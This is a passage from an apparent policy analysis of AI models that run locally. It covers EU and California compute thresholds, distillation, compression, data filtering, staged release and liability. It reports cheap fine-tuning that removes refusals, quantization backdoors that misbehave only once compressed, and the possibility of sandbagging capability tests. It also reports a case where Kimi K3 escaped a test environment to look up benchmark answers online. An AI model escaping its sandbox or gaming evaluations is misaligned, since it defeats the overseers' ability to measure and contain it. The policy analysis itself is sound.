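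The claim that local models add little risk is most convincing for small models and simple tasks. A search engine is a better source of facts than a small model. Hosted models can write better text for almost nothing, and judging by Biasini's logs, their safeguards are often easy to get around. But a search engine doesn't write personalised messages or code, so it isn't a fair comparison for every misuse.

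The claim is weaker for people whom providers are trying to keep out. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who automatically register new accounts and switch between them to get anonymous access to the best hosted models. Getting around bans evidently takes some effort, which they could avoid by running a model locally, so they seem to find the better models worth it for some work. This could change as small models catch up with today's hosted ones.

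## What can laws and developers do about models that run locally?

Developers control a model until they publish its weights. After that, only distributors, device makers and law enforcement can act. The strictest rules for AI developers apply only to models far larger than those that run on phones, and controls built into devices would greatly reduce owners' privacy while stopping few determined people. The most useful steps are therefore precautions developers take before release and ordinary laws on what people do with the model.

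### Compute thresholds

Several governments identify potentially dangerous models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many.

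According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, training compute is an appealing measure because a developer can estimate it in advance, an authority can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article recommends thresholds only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for ordinary language models:

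**training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Two of the small models in the guidelines were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training a 3B model on that much text takes about 6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
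|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 0.6B model in the guidelines | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 1.7B model in the guidelines | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7% | 0.37% |
| 3B model (illustration) | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 9B model (illustration) | 36 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 19% | 1.9% |

The 3B model's training compute is about 1/15 of the EU threshold and 1/150 of California's. The model would need over 550 trillion training tokens to reach the EU threshold.

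Training compute also becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, after about three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only the compute that trained the 3B model, although a model that small might still be unable to store as many facts.

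A threshold low enough to include the 3B model would also include many harmless models. Puri suggests judging models by what they can do, for example how well they deceive or persuade people. But such tests need expert staff and go out of date quickly, and a dishonest developer could train a model to fail them on purpose.

The EU already has a limited version of this approach. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Phone-sized models trail the most advanced ones by at least a year and a half, so they are unlikely to qualify.

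### Do distilled and compressed models escape?

A small model can get much of its ability from a large one, and the guidelines treat some ways of transferring that ability differently from others.

The developer of a distilled model has to count the compute used to generate its training text, unless that text is publicly available, but not the compute used to train the teacher model that wrote it. If the teacher uses 100 billion weights per token and writes a trillion tokens, then at two operations per weight this adds 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the EU threshold. A phone-sized model distilled from a systemic-risk model can therefore stay far below the threshold.

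When a developer reuses a model's weights, the compute that produced them counts towards the new model's total, so compressing a model doesn't reduce that total. Bonsai 27B, for example, is a compressed version of Qwen3.6 27B. If Qwen3.6 27B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the EU threshold. A 46B model trained on the same amount of text would reach the threshold. Compressed to Bonsai's 1.125 bits per weight, it would take up about 6.5 GB and might just fit on an expensive phone.

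The person who compresses or retrains a model usually has no duties under these rules. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3B model in the table, that threshold is about 2.2 × 10²³ operations.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute. Sokhansanj cites one group that used 100 examples and an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly all the harmful requests it had refused. Another group removed almost all the safeguards from models with up to 70 billion weights for less than $200. At 100 trillion operations per second, an hour comes to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and a third of the 3B model's training compute is about 600,000 times that. The rule protects people who adapt a model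 for harmless purposes, but it also exempts those who remove its safeguards.

### What the EU requires of small open models

The AI Act also has duties for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. All but one of the seven small language models in the guidelines exceed this figure, the exception being BitNet b1.58 2B4T. The figure is only indicative, and the Commission also considers the range of tasks a model can do. The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

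| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes, even if open-source |

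For a typical open-source model on a phone, the Act's rules for model developers therefore require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but no safety tests.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, charge nothing for the model, and license it so that anyone can use, change and share it. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires large companies to obtain a separate licence, but the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions.

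Developers outside the EU must follow these rules if they offer a model there. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Restricting access can stop new official downloads, but people would still have their existing copies.

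The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* refers to reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models excludes open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, so some developers try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. That model has about 2.8 trillion weights and would take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits per weight, too much for any phone, but a developer could use the same method on a small model.

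Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplied.

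| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing open models beyond what closed ones could already do. It argues that open models also help people find flaws in old software that rarely gets a security review.

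Filtering training data may work better for specialised knowledge than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9B models from scratch without text related to biological threats. The models did poorly on questions about that subject but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

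This protection has limits. By the same rule of thumb, retraining a 6.9B model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a day and a half at 100 trillion operations per second, so computing power is a small obstacle. Finding enough suitable text may be a bigger one. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool could supply some of what the developer left out.

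Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A developer who removed everything useful to a hacker would also make the model worse at fixing bugs.

### Testing the versions people will run

Most people who run a model locally use a compressed version, so developers need to test those as well as the original. Compression may change how a model refuses requests, and an attacker can exploit differences between the two versions. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, created models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantization, for example by writing insecure code.

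A developer can test its own official files, but not every version that others make. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it for a new task. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss this damage.

Developers can also release a model in stages, first on their own servers and later as a download. During the first stage, they can still correct or withdraw it. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American government institutes for AI testing examined the model's hacking abilities before that date. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced a similar gap of 12 days for K3.1 Pro.

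Less than two weeks may not be enough time to find serious problems. K3 drew attention in August, after its weights were due to be released, because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a stricter version, in which developers would make a model more open only as they show that doing so is safe. Government institutes would set the risk thresholds and test methods. However, one cautious company achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model. The report notes that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might pose chemical, biological and nuclear risks, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks.

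### Websites, app stores, operating systems and chips

Once the weights are public, other companies could try to control who gets a model or what it does on a device.

| Where | Possible checks | Cost to users | Ways around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | The model's description, files and answers to test prompts, or the user's identity | Identity checks create a record of who downloaded what | Another site or a memory card |
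| App store | The model and safeguards in each app | The store's owner decides which models people can easily use | Apps from elsewhere, or a PC |
| Operating system | Which models run, or what people type and receive | Scanning exposes private text, and a list of approved models blocks the owner's own | A different operating system |
| Chip | Whether an approved company has digitally signed the model | Owners need permission to run a modified model | An older chip |

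**Hosting sites** can act least intrusively, because they can test public files without looking at anyone's device. Hugging Face removed a model trained on hateful posts from the forum 4chan, but Sokhansanj notes that people could still download it elsewhere. Blocking exact copies is also not enough, since compressing a model slightly differently produces a file that no longer matches.

The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, as the model's provider. A model keeps its open-source exemption even if the site verifies users' identities, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate. Identity checks could make sense for a model with unusual risks, but for ordinary small models they would mainly burden law-abiding users.

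Sokhansanj suggests that open-source communities monitor public projects themselves. The projects' code, training data and error reports are often visible, so volunteers could spot risky projects early and certify responsible ones. This monitoring would miss anyone who modifies a model in private.

**App stores** could require developers to name the model their app uses, describe its safeguards and provide a way to report harmful answers. But Google and Apple also make the built-in models that compete with these apps, so stricter rules could favour their own products. App stores have no control over someone who runs Ollama on a Raspberry Pi.

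**Operating systems** could scan prompts and answers, but Sokhansanj rejects this kind of monitoring, and it would remove a main reason to run a model locally. A filter would also make mistakes. Puri points out that a script for a fraudulent phone call can look much like one for ordinary telemarketing.

Sokhansanj proposes optional "ethical runtime environments" instead. These would let owners set their own limits and check that nobody has tampered with the model. A parent could restrict what a child's assistant discusses, a therapist could block answers that might harm patients, and a researcher could keep a log. The software could also pause the model when it crosses a limit and resume only with the user's permission. This would help people who want protection, but anyone planning to misuse the model could switch the software off.

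**Chips** have little information that could reveal misuse, because they multiply numbers in much the same way whether a model is writing a fraudulent email or a birthday greeting. Some processors have a protected area that could check a model's digital signature, but a rule that only signed models may run would stop hobbyists and researchers from running models they make themselves. It also wouldn't affect existing devices, and even a laptop from 2011 can run a 7B model slowly. Export controls don't prevent local use either, because they target powerful data-centre chips, while the MacBook chips in Puri's comparison are freely available.

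Another option is to label AI-generated text and images. China and the EU require such labels, but someone who controls the model can turn off the labelling, and other AI tools can remove the labels. Sokhansanj also worries that mandatory tracing would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as political activists, so he prefers voluntary labels.

### Companies that use local models

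According to Cooley, a company that runs an open-weight model itself has to secure the system, control access, monitor use and comply with privacy law. A clinic with an offline assistant, for example, still has to protect the patient records on its devices.

The company may also bear more of the legal risk. Providers of hosted models often promise to cover certain claims against their customers, such as copyright claims, but the publisher of a free model may not. Cooley therefore recommends having people review the output and carefully checking where the weights came from, especially if someone else has modified them.

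Licences offer weaker protection against misuse. Many forbid uses such as harassment or disinformation, but Sokhansanj doubts that developers can enforce these terms. Copyright may not cover model weights. Companies that want to protect their reputation may still follow a licence, but criminals have little reason to.

Governments can also regulate particular uses. Canada requires federal agencies to assess the likely effects of certain automated systems before using them. Such a rule can apply equally to a model in a data centre and one on an office laptop.

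### People who cause harm

Fraud, blackmail and breaking into computers are crimes whether the offender used a hosted model, a local one or none. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a 2026 amendment also extends the Act's restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse.

The main difficulty is finding the offender without a provider's logs. But a fraudster still has to contact victims and receive their money, which gives investigators other leads. Puri recommends protecting the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory access for someone trying to make a biological weapon. Media literacy and better reporting of AI incidents could also make attacks less effective. These measures also work against misuse of hosted models, but they take money and cooperation to set up.

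It is often less clear who should pay for accidental harm. If a clinic's offline assistant gives dangerous advice, the fault could lie with the model's developer, the person who compressed it, the app maker or the clinic. Sokhansanj reports that, under the prevailing view, whoever deploys the AI is potentially liable, but courts have barely tested this. The EU proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

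Sokhansanj proposes a "safe harbour", which would protect developers and users from some legal claims if they had taken reasonable precautions. Developers might have to document a model's risks and test its safeguards, while app makers would have to follow the developer's safety instructions. Ohio has a similar law for companies that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. A safe harbour could encourage small developers to work openly instead of hiding their projects for fear of being sued.

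Whether a safe harbour worked would depend on its details. Critics say the data-breach laws can give powerful companies immunity without making customers safer. A California bill from 2025 would have given AI developers a safe harbour if they accepted oversight by an approved private organisation, but Sokhansanj asks who would run such organisations and how they would stay independent of the industry.

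Sokhansanj would also let regulators, professional bodies and open-source communities each develop rules for their own field. Doctors, for instance, could set standards for medical AI assistants that teachers would not need. This would let groups try different rules, but people who want to avoid strict ones could look for the most permissive group.
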